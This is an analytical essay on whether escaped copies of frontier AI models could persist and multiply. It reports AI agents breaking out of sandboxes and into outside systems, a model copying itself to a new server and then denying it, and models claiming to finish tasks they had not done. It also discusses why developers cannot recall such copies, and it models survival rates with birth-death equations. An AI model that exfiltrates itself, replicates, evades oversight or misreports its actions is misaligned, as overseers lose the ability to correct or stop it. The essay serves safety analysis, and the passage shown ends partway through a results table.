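# If Escaped AI Models Circulate: Incentives and System Dynamics versus Model Capability as the Focus of AI Safety

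## What an uncontrolled copy is, and whether one exists

An uncontrolled copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a running copy that no accountable person or organisation can observe, correct and switch off. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, has so far dealt mostly with models held by a known developer, who tests what a new model can do and adds safeguards if it shows dangerous abilities. A copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would fall outside this arrangement if it ran on machines that nobody responsible could find or reach. This leads to the conditional claim that once one such copy turns up, the main safety problem shifts from what a single model can do to the incentives, deployment conditions and interactions that determine what circulating copies do.

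By early December 2026, nobody had confirmed an escaped copy of a frontier model. But AI systems had broken out of test environments and into other people's computers, and headlines about "escaped" AI often treated these events as if the model itself had escaped. Understanding why it had not requires knowing what a model physically is and where it is stored.

### Weights, inference and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers a little at a time, using a vast amount of text and many practice tasks, until the output is good enough. The finished weights are stored in one or more files. To run the model, a process called inference, software loads the weights into a processor's memory, combines them with the user's input and produces a reply one fragment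 of a word at a time.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model, since inference software is free and widely available. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice that a copy has been taken. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet.

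A stolen model can't run until a person or an AI system finds hardware for it, and that hardware is expensive. Leading developers do not publish the size of their models, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. To run at a useful speed, it has to be in the fast memory of specialised processors. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would need thirteen chips, and each conversation in progress takes up some more. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the memory needed but somewhat lowers the model's quality. Buying this hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but compute providers rent it out by the hour.

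A model on its own only turns input into output. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop. At each step, the harness sends the model a description of the task so far, the model outputs an action to take, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. An agent is a model running in a harness and taking actions towards a goal.

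These parts usually run on different computers. One server does the inference, another runs the loop, and the agent's commands take effect on a third machine. During training and testing, the third machine is often a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. An agent can therefore do damage on a distant machine without its weights ever leaving the developer's data centre.

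### Breaking in, breaking out and getting away

A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission. This can produce an uncontrolled copy, as can theft by a person or publication of the weights followed by anonymous use. Self-exfiltration does not always end in an uncontrolled copy. If the copy lands on a rented server and the compute provider finds it and shuts it down, the developer has suffered a serious security breach, but no uncontrolled copy remains.

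Most of the events that newspapers call escapes are other kinds of incident. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals have done this for decades, at a worldwide cost that Sourbut puts at trillions of dollars a year, and defenders largely manage the problem by finding and fixing weak points before attackers use them. Breaking out means that an agent leaves the environment its developer confined it to. Full escape means that it also takes its weights with it.

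One event can combine several of these. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had broken out of their sandbox and then into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed incidents later that month that sound similar, and the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* calls both companies' cases escapes. Miner (2026) reads Anthropic's disclosure differently in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its model Claude reached the real systems of outside organisations. The test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at the company that ran the tests with Anthropic gave it access.

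Miner has the stronger argument. Claude broke into real systems, but it did not break out of containment, because no working barrier was in place. That does not excuse its behaviour. In one incident it continued after its own reasoning had identified the target as real, and in another it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. But the distinction matters because checking the connections before each test can fix a misconfigured network, while an agent that defeats a working barrier requires a better one. OpenAI's agents were not the first to break out, however. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, points to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. That model got out of its sandbox onto the open internet and posted on public web pages without instruction.

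The remaining item on Sourbut's list is insider infiltration, in which AI works against an organisation from within. The form that matters most here is a model running without permission inside its own developer's data centre. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses "rogue deployment" for a model that runs outside its developer's safety measures, and distinguishes external deployments from internal ones. In an external one, the weights leave and the model runs on hardware the developer does not control, perhaps after further training to remove its safety training. In an internal one, the weights stay and the model runs on the developer's own hardware, so it does not need to find thirteen chips elsewhere. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy, thinks that models doing software engineering inside an AI company would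 quite likely choose one of these kinds of rogue deployment if they were secretly working against the company.

Evidence on the internal variety is indirect. In February and March 2026 the evaluation group METR examined the internal agents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI with the companies' cooperation. It judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have kept them hidden from people indefinitely. The case closest to a real instance came from Alibaba, whose researchers reported in March that an experimental agent called ROME had diverted processors allocated to it during training, according to Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that ROME started a second copy of itself.

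### Hard cases

The definition of an uncontrolled copy needs to be more precise before it can be applied to real cases. "Accountable" has to mean that a court, a regulator or a contract can hold an identifiable party responsible for what the copy does. "Can" is more useful if it requires both the means to act and an ordinary record, such as an invoice, an account or a log, that leads from the copy to whoever has those means. On a looser reading, no copy is ever uncontrolled, because every computer belongs to somebody who could in principle unplug it. Because the definition joins observing, correcting and switching off with "and", a copy is uncontrolled if accountable people lack even one of these powers.

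Suppose a criminal gang steals the weights of a frontier model and runs them. The gang can watch the copy, retrain it and turn it off, but the copy still counts as uncontrolled because nobody accountable can do any of these things. This definition suits anyone who has to respond to the copy, since neither the developer nor the police can recall it. The gang's copy does mainly what the gang wants, whereas a self-exfiltrated model would act on whatever goals its training had left in it, so evidence about one is of little use for predicting the other. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with a RAND researcher about protecting weights, includes rogue states as well as hackers among the possible thieves. Copies stolen by states are harder to classify, because a state agency answers to its own government but not to anyone the developer or the copy's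 victims could appeal to.

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, so the question of control applies to a whole population of copies. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, a news-tracking website, records a contained demonstration by researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. Their AI-driven worm spread through a test network of 33 machines and ran its own inference on the processors of those it had taken over. The researchers could watch every copy and stop them all. If someone released a worm like this with an open-weight model inside, the owner of an infected machine could switch off the copy on that machine after finding it, but nobody could switch off the rest. The model's developer couldn't help either. A developer can fix a newly discovered weakness in a closed model on its own servers, but the Center for AI Safety notes that it has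 very little control over what people do with an open one. Each undiscovered copy would be uncontrolled, but the model would not have exfiltrated itself, because its weights were public from the start.

An agent whose owner has forgotten it is a milder problem, and probably a common one. For example, a company might set up an agent to sort its correspondence, and the agent might keep sorting after the project ends and the staff move on. It may do harm, but the monthly bill still identifies an owner who can inspect the agent, change its instructions or close the account. If the owner stops paying, the compute provider will soon stop the agent. Such an agent is neglected, but it would be uncontrolled only if the records linking it to an owner were also lost, for instance if it used an open-weight model on a machine whose owner had gone out of business and whose new owner did not know what was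 on it.

An agent can also leave the developer's computers while its weights stay there. Its harness, with the agent's memory and tools, runs on an outside computer and sends every request to the developer's servers through a stolen or fraudulently opened account. No copy of the model has escaped, and the developer can read the requests, retrain the model and block the account, provided it can identify the account among all its customers. The case therefore narrowly fails the definition of an uncontrolled copy. But if investigators checked only whether the weights had left after an incident, they would find nothing wrong while the agent kept running.

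JadePuffer is a real case that is hard to classify. Sysdig, a cloud security company, gave this name to the attacker behind an extortion attack in late June 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, assessed it as the first documented case of ransomware (an attack that locks up a victim's data and demands payment) in which a language model drove the whole operation. The attacker got into an exposed server, moved on to a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. The program displayed the encryption key once but didn't save it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

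Sysdig saw only the commands that reached the victims' machines, more than 600 of them, and not the model itself. Many contained plain-English comments on why a given target came next, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, a fix for the exact fault followed 31 seconds later. The attacker also responded to ordinary prose planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. Clark's remaining evidence, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is ambiguous. The address is a standard example from programmers' documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so it may belong to the attacker.

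This is good evidence that a model did most of the work, but it doesn't establish who was in charge. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel argues that a human operator still directs the model, and that the lost key suggests the operator is unskilled. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that the agent did not accomplish every step, though it made the attack faster and simpler for the person or group behind it. In August, *What Makes a Warning Shot?* described JadePuffer as still at large, and Sysdig has since reported the same attacker using ransomware built to destroy AI models.

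So the operator can presumably observe, correct and stop the agent, but nobody has identified the operator. Whether anyone accountable can stop it depends on whether it uses a commercial model or a privately run open-weight one. Clark could not establish which, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration and does not name the model. If the operator buys or steals access to a commercial model, the provider can cut that access off and there is no uncontrolled copy. If the operator runs an open-weight model on private machines, the copy is uncontrolled in the same way as the gang's stolen one would be. In both cases somebody put the model to work, so it did not escape by itself.

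### The position in December 2026

On 9 October 2026 Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". Seven weeks later Miner sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into OpenAI's break-out, Anthropic's misconfigured tests, flaws security researchers had found in coding tools' sandboxes, and an Anthropic study that measured escape rates in a baited test environment. No frontier model's weights left the developer in any of these cases.

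In staged tests, models have tried to transfer themselves to other servers. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, describes one test in which a model found messages about its replacement, ran code to transfer itself to a new server, and denied having done so when a user asked. The models most prone to scheming behaved in similar ways 10 to 15 percent of the time. Critics objected to how the testers had framed the model's goal. The objection is fair as far as real-world frequency is concerned, because a test designed to give a model both a motive and an opportunity cannot measure how often the two would occur together elsewhere.

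Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model and run it anonymously, so uncontrolled copies in the strict sense almost certainly exist already, though nobody knows how many. An uncontrolled copy of a frontier model that its developer had meant to keep private would be new.

Full escape is usually considered harder than breaking out of a sandbox because the sandbox runs on a computer that does not hold the model's weights. After taking over the sandbox, an agent would still have to reach the servers that hold them, which developers guard closely because the weights are very valuable to competitors. It would then have to move a very large file past limits on outgoing data. The size of the file helps the defender. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than eleven days if the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second.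 A server that sends out only text can operate under a tight cap.

It is a good argument, but it depends on barriers inside the company holding after the outer one has failed, and July's events were not reassuring about that. OpenAI had designed its sandboxes to be separate from both its internal infrastructure and the public internet. The agents nonetheless gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they accessed credentials for several internal systems. The separation that matters for self-exfiltration may well have held, since a cluster that supports virtual machines need not be near the weights.

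Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had done most of the damage and announced tighter control over access to weights in general. Quarantine keeps a model from running again on the company's own machines, but it cannot rule out that a copy left earlier. According to the Center for AI Safety, the agents had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised. Some critics therefore want developers to prove, after every break-out, that no copy is still running.

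## The argument that the safety problem would change

AI safety work deals with one model at a time, and OpenAI's quarantine of one model's weights after the July break-out was a typical measure. A developer tests a new model, adds any safeguards it needs, and then releases it or holds it back. If trouble appears later, the developer can withdraw the model from use because it runs every copy. After an escape, the developer would no longer run every copy, which is the starting point of the argument for changing the focus of safety work.

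### One model at a time

Developers publish this procedure in safety frameworks, which are rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. The frameworks depend on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" in the first category if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. "Critical" covers dangers with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards even during development.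 OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The procedure faced a hard test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that this finding and the Hugging Face incident had led the company to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold and began to monitor all uses of Astra that involved tools. It later announced that it would release Astra but at first limit access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety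 documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

Anthropic's rules are looser in form. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. It usually recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm much more likely. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough.

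All of this assumes that the developer has the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, behavioural tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse once customers have access. An escaped copy would be at none of these stages.

### The changed status of replication

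Early frameworks treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to set up running copies of itself without human help, as a danger in its own right. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that both companies have since lowered its status. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made replication a trigger for ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, which are graded sets of safeguards. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024 according to the dates in Anthropic's version history (2026), made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds. The four thresholds in Version 3.4, which took effect in July, cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

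OpenAI at first tracked replication as part of a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it split that category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked category and making "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" a research category. OpenAI still studies replication, but Air and colleagues note that it no longer delays releases. The company's reason for the change was that its threat models, which describe how replication would lead to severe harm, were not yet mature enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August it promised to revise the framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is organised around the same three tracked categories.

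OpenAI's demotion of replication is smaller than it looks. OpenAI counts replication as a separate danger only if a model could survive, resist shutdown, gather resources and cause severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore fall under cybersecurity, where thresholds still apply. The framework also lists the risk that a model with strong cyber ability and long-range autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so damage OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk.

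Anthropic's thresholds leave a wider gap. Its threshold for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend) applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic mainly has in mind models working inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors. An escaped copy on a rented server would not meet either condition. Anthropic does recommend that developers show that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, but only at the threshold for automated research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

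Meanwhile, models have become better at spreading. In May 2026, Air and colleagues got several models to copy a complete working system onto deliberately vulnerable test machines. A model could improve further at spreading without triggering new safeguards at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it would trigger them only through its hacking skill.

### Five premises

Nobody appears to have published a full argument that one escaped copy would change the main task of AI safety, so the version below is a reconstruction.

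1. Nobody can recall an escaped copy.
2. Whether copies last depends on computing power, money and how quickly people remove them.
3. The incentives of people and organisations decide those conditions.
4. The harm then comes from interactions that tests of one model do not measure.
5. Effort spent on the surroundings therefore reduces more harm than effort spent on measuring or limiting new models.

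If somebody runs a stolen frontier model on rented processors, the developer cannot stop it. The copy keeps running as long as somebody pays the bill and the compute provider leaves the account open, and the provider may have little reason to look closely at an account that earns it money. What the copy does depends partly on whether other agents accept its instructions or people agree to work for it. On this view, requiring compute providers to check their customers might prevent more harm than another round of tests on next year's model.

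Several published positions come close to this argument. The closest in spirit is *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote for Foreign Policy after the Hugging Face incident. Schneier calls all attempts to control AI models "futile", including restricted access, export controls, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. He argues that most apply in only one country and that most do not affect models people run on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just published the weights of Kimi K3, which he says rivals the best American models, and he estimates any remaining American lead at a few months.

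Schneier concludes that defenders need the best AI available. He cites Hugging Face, which could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse an attack against it because both companies restrict their models' cybersecurity abilities. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Limits on models can therefore hinder work to make their surroundings safer. But calling such limits "futile" goes too far, because if a restriction delays attackers by a few months, software owners can use that time to find and repair weaknesses. Schneier's argument also rests on how many capable models are already in circulation, so it would apply even if no model ever escaped.

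EleutherAI, a research group, models the AI labour that builds future AI as two competing pools, a cooperative one that helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems and an uncooperative one that makes this harder. Each pool reproduces itself at some rate, the cooperative pool accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, and people detect and repair part of the misbehaviour. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Halving the accidental production would bring the share just below 10 percent. Researchers could not find either result by testing a single model, because both depend on how the rates compare.

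This supports the idea that rates and competition can matter more than any one system. It is weaker evidence about escaped copies, because the model concerns successive generations inside AI development. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which EleutherAI says is not true today. It draws on earlier work, including *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that incentives could erode human control step by step even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

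Anthropic has moved partly in the same direction. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 version, Anthropic writes that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and worries that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. But the ecosystem it describes consists of competing developers that still control their models.

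### The strong and the weak version

System-level dynamics are outcomes that arise from interactions among many agents, people and institutions, and that cannot be determined from the properties of any single model. Work on them includes rules for compute providers, checks on payments, repairs to vulnerable software and research on groups of agents. Capability work means measuring and limiting what new models can do. The strong version of the claim is that, after an escape, system-level work replaces capability work as the main task, while the weak version is that both are needed.

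The weak version needs only the first premise and either the second or the fourth. If the developer cannot recall the copy, and the copy's survival depends on compute, money and removal, then faster removal does some good that no test of the next model could do, and somebody should work on it. The same is true of changing the conditions under which agents interact, if the harm arises from their interactions. People can still change those conditions even if nobody can influence whether the copy survives. The premise about incentives affects whether fines, rewards or purely technical measures are likely to work.

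The strong version of the argument depends on all five premises. If incentives did not matter, removing copies would be a technical job for security teams, and much less of the environment around the models would need to change. If tests of a single model could predict the harm, measuring models would still be the best way to locate the danger.

The fifth premise does not follow from the first four, even if they are all true. Suppose that the expected harm, *H*, is the number of lasting copies, *N*, multiplied by the average harm that each does, *h*. Halving either *N* or *h* then halves *H*. Even if the surroundings alone determined the number of copies, a given budget might still reduce *h* by a larger proportion than it could reduce *N*, for instance by keeping the next and more dangerous model from escaping.

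Interactions between copies could change the result of the comparison in premise 5. *N* copies form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 copies form 4,950 pairs and 50 copies form 1,225. If harm grew in proportion to the number of pairs, halving the copies would cut it by about three quarters, and removal would be much more valuable. Whether harm grows this way depends on how agents behave in groups. The comparison also has to count the harm from models that never escape, which makes premise 5 the hardest of the five to establish.

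### Can anyone recall an escaped copy?

A developer can normally recall a closed model easily, because its users never have a copy of it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a copy on somebody else's processors would not be connected to it.

The developer's other controls fail for the same reason. It can retrain a model to remove a dangerous habit, but an escaped copy keeps the old weights. It can ban a customer's account, but someone running a stolen copy doesn't need one. Monitoring works only if requests pass through the developer's computers. The plan Anthropic published in 2024 for its ASL-3 safeguards had four layers: access controls, automatic filters on requests and replies, slower analysis of what the filters let through, and a rapid response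 to newly discovered ways around the other three. All four are separate from the weights, as is the monitoring OpenAI introduced for its research models. An escaped copy would keep only what training had put into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whoever holds the copy may be able to train that away.

People other than the developer can still limit the damage an escaped copy does. A compute provider can switch off a server, and police can seize one, if they know where it is and have authority there. Banks and payment companies can block the money that pays for rented processors. Software owners can fix the weaknesses a copy would use to get into their systems, which reduces the damage even if nobody finds the copy. The developer can ask for all these things but cannot order them. It keeps an identical set of weights, so it can study how the copy is likely to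 behave, at least until somebody retrains the copy.

These levers can remove a copy, and they may amount to a recall if there is only one, on a server whose owner cooperates. More copies make this much harder. Air and colleagues write that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent by acting at a single point, because "every copy must be disabled". If searchers have a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding every copy is about 60 percent for 10 copies (0.95¹⁰), 8 percent for 50, and 0.6 percent for 100. In practice, the chances would not be fully independent. A shared payment account could expose many copies at once, while copies in a country that refuses to cooperate might all survive.

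The searchers would also have to find copies that are not running. Weights on a disk use no processor, send no messages and produce no bill for specialised chips. They are not strictly an uncontrolled copy, but anyone with the hardware can turn them into one. After a successful search, the searchers might know of no remaining copy, but they could hardly prove that none existed.

### The LLaMA leak

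The best-known attempt to recall a language model's weights failed. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and shared the weights with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Torrents let users download a file in pieces from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that helped people obtain the weights, but people who had already downloaded them still had copies they could share.

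The model also soon became easier to use. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford University researchers had spent less than $600 retraining that version to follow instructions. In July, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a developer cannot recall weights on its own once many people have them. It is weaker evidence about what a determined search could achieve. Many people wanted LLaMA and saw little wrong in sharing it, the police were not looking for it, and Meta soon stopped trying to keep such models secret. If a dangerous model escaped, governments might treat possession of it as a serious crime, and most compute providers would probably refuse to run it. LLaMA survived because thousands of people chose to keep it, which fits the premise that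 whether copies last depends on incentives.

Open-weight models have since made this situation common. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 either, and Schneier's argument in Foreign Policy relies partly on that model being free and open. If he is right about the gap of a few months, the case for more system-level work already applies to models not far behind the frontier, without any escape. This supports the weak version of the argument but makes it harder to see one escaped copy as a turning point. An escape would add a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to distribute, and possibly one that acts on its own goals.

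### A frozen copy

A sceptic could accept that an escaped model cannot be recalled but argue that this matters less than it seems, because the copy's weights do not improve with use while developers keep producing stronger models. If open-weight models catch up within months, the copy would soon offer a criminal nothing that an ordinary download would not. Defenders would also have newer models than the escaped copy. Schneier expects new models to attack software that older models wrote, but an ageing copy would increasingly have to attack software written by newer models.

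The reply is right about the weights but less so about the whole agent. A better harness can make the same model more capable. Schneier cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Claude Mythos's results in finding software vulnerabilities. Whoever holds the weights can also train them further, as the Stanford researchers did with LLaMA, and an agent with enough hardware and skill might do this itself. A copy also does not have to keep up with the best-defended targets as long as some computers are never updated. Freezing probably limits how long an escaped model remains unusually dangerous, perhaps to months, but it can do a great deal of harm in that time.

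The sceptic also argues that the copy may be hard to run. LLaMA is a poor guide here because its smallest version, at half a byte per weight, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in a laptop's memory. A model with a trillion weights, compressed in the same way, still takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven H100 chips, instead of the thirteen it would need at one byte per weight. Few people own such hardware, and those who rent it leave records with the compute provider. The hardware requirement means that fewer copies run and that those running are easier to find. But it does not give the developer a way to switch them off, and it does little to stop anyone from keeping the file until suitable chips become cheaper.

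## Whether escaped copies could persist and multiply

Even if nobody can recall an escaped copy, many things can stop it from running. It may run out of money, a compute provider may close its account, or the owner of a hijacked server may notice that the machine has slowed and shut the copy down. A population of copies lasts only if new ones start at least as fast as old ones stop.

Two numbers describe this race. The acquisition rate, *b*, is the average number of new running copies that each copy gives rise to per week. The removal rate, *d*, is the share of copies that stop running per week, for any reason. The letters stand for birth and death because biologists use the same mathematics for animals and bacteria.

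### A balance of two rates

The linear birth-death model, the simplest version, assumes that every copy has the same *b* and *d*, that neither rate changes over time, and that the fate of one copy has no effect on the others. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* weeks is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp((*b* − *d*) × *t*)

In an invented example where *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, the average copy starts another one every two weeks and lasts two and a half weeks. The expected number of copies then grows at a net rate of 0.1 a week and doubles in about 7 weeks (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.1). If defenders raise *d* to 0.6, they shorten the average copy's life by less than a week, to a little under twelve days, but that is enough to make the expected number halve in about 7 weeks instead.

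The expected number hides a great deal of luck, especially when there is only one copy at the start. Call the chance that its line eventually dies out *q*. Either somebody removes the copy before it has started another, which happens with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or it starts a second copy first. In the second case two separate lines have to die out, and the chance of that is *q*². So

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

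The solutions are 1 and *d*/*b*, and when *b* exceeds *d*, the probability of dying out is *d*/*b*. If *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, the line of a single copy dies out with probability 0.8, even though conditions favour growth. The probability that ten separate lines all die out is about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰).

Lines that die out usually do so early. In the same example, about 72 percent of lines that start from a single copy have died out after ten weeks, which is nine in ten of all that ever will. The surviving lines contain nearly ten copies each on average. A search in the first weeks is therefore much more likely to remove every copy in a line than an equally good search later.

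Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, apply the same comparison to AI systems that earn enough to fund their own operation. They say persistence becomes practical once copies replicate faster than they are taken down. That is right for a large population, but it overstates the chance of survival for a single escaped copy, which may well die out with all its descendants even when replication is faster.

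A shrinking population could still do damage before it dies out. With *d* at 0.6, each original copy gives rise to five others on average before its line ends. Ten escaped copies would produce about fifty more, although the whole population would be gone within a year in about 99 percent of cases.

### Limited hardware, learning defenders and teamwork

The acquisition rate would fall as copies spread, because each copy needs a machine and unoccupied ones would become harder to find. Suppose there are *K* machines that copies could use, and the acquisition rate falls in proportion to the share already taken. The number of copies then levels off at *K* × (1 − *d*/*b*). With 1,000 usable machines, *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the population settles at around 200. Raising the removal rate *d* to 0.45 halves that to 100, so better removal is useful even if it can't eradicate the copies.

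Defenders would also learn from the first copy they find. They could search for others like it, and software owners could close the weaknesses that let it in, so *d* would rise and *b* would fall. Copies with improved harnesses could push both rates the other way. Copies that share a weakness, such as a common payment account, could also fail together, which makes extinction more likely than if they failed independently at the same average rates. On the other hand, in the model a removed copy is gone for good, but in practice somebody may have kept the file.

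The assumption that copies work alone may matter most. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model agents that work together. In each period, all *N* agents make one joint attempt to obtain more computing power, which succeeds with a probability *p*(*N*) that rises with the size of the group. Success adds κ new agents for every existing one, while a share μ of the existing agents disappears each period. The population grows only if κ*p*(*N*) exceeds μ, so a group below some critical size shrinks and a group above it grows, even if the agents in both are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

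In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs to succeed 20 percent of the time to maintain its size. Each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent of its previous value, so the critical size, at which the group can sustain itself, is about 463 agents. This result depends very strongly on the assumed gain from teamwork. If the exponent that describes that gain were twice as large, the critical size would be 86, and if it were half as large, about 13,400. Nobody has measured the exponent for this task, and Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a framework for experiments rather than a forecast.

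A threshold of this kind would reduce the danger from a lone escaped copy, which would start far below it, but a mass escape might start above it. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity stop at 16. They hold the removal rate and the supply of hardware constant, but acknowledge that larger populations may face a higher risk of detection. If that risk rises quickly enough with numbers, it could cancel the gain from teamwork.

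### Tests of the ability to replicate

No escaped population exists in which to measure *b*, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) provides the baseline. It is a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. It divides replication into obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. When only the hardest version of each kind was counted, it met that standard on 9 of the 20.

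Models could rent servers and move cryptocurrency, but they never got past a simulated identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet. They had tested the parts separately. Failing one part probably means a model cannot replicate, but a model that can do every part may still fail to combine them. For example, if each of four steps independently succeeds 60 percent of the time, all four succeed in only 13 percent of attempts. The scores may also have understated the models' ability. AISI's *RepliBench*, a shorter account of the work, mentions models that claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others that noticed the simulation and then refused to continue.

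Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says models remained better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages.

The May 2026 study by Air and colleagues, of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the steps together. In each run, the researchers told a model to break into a named machine and set up a working copy of a language model there, along with its harness. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they instead copied Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion weights.

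| Model (release of commercial models) | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
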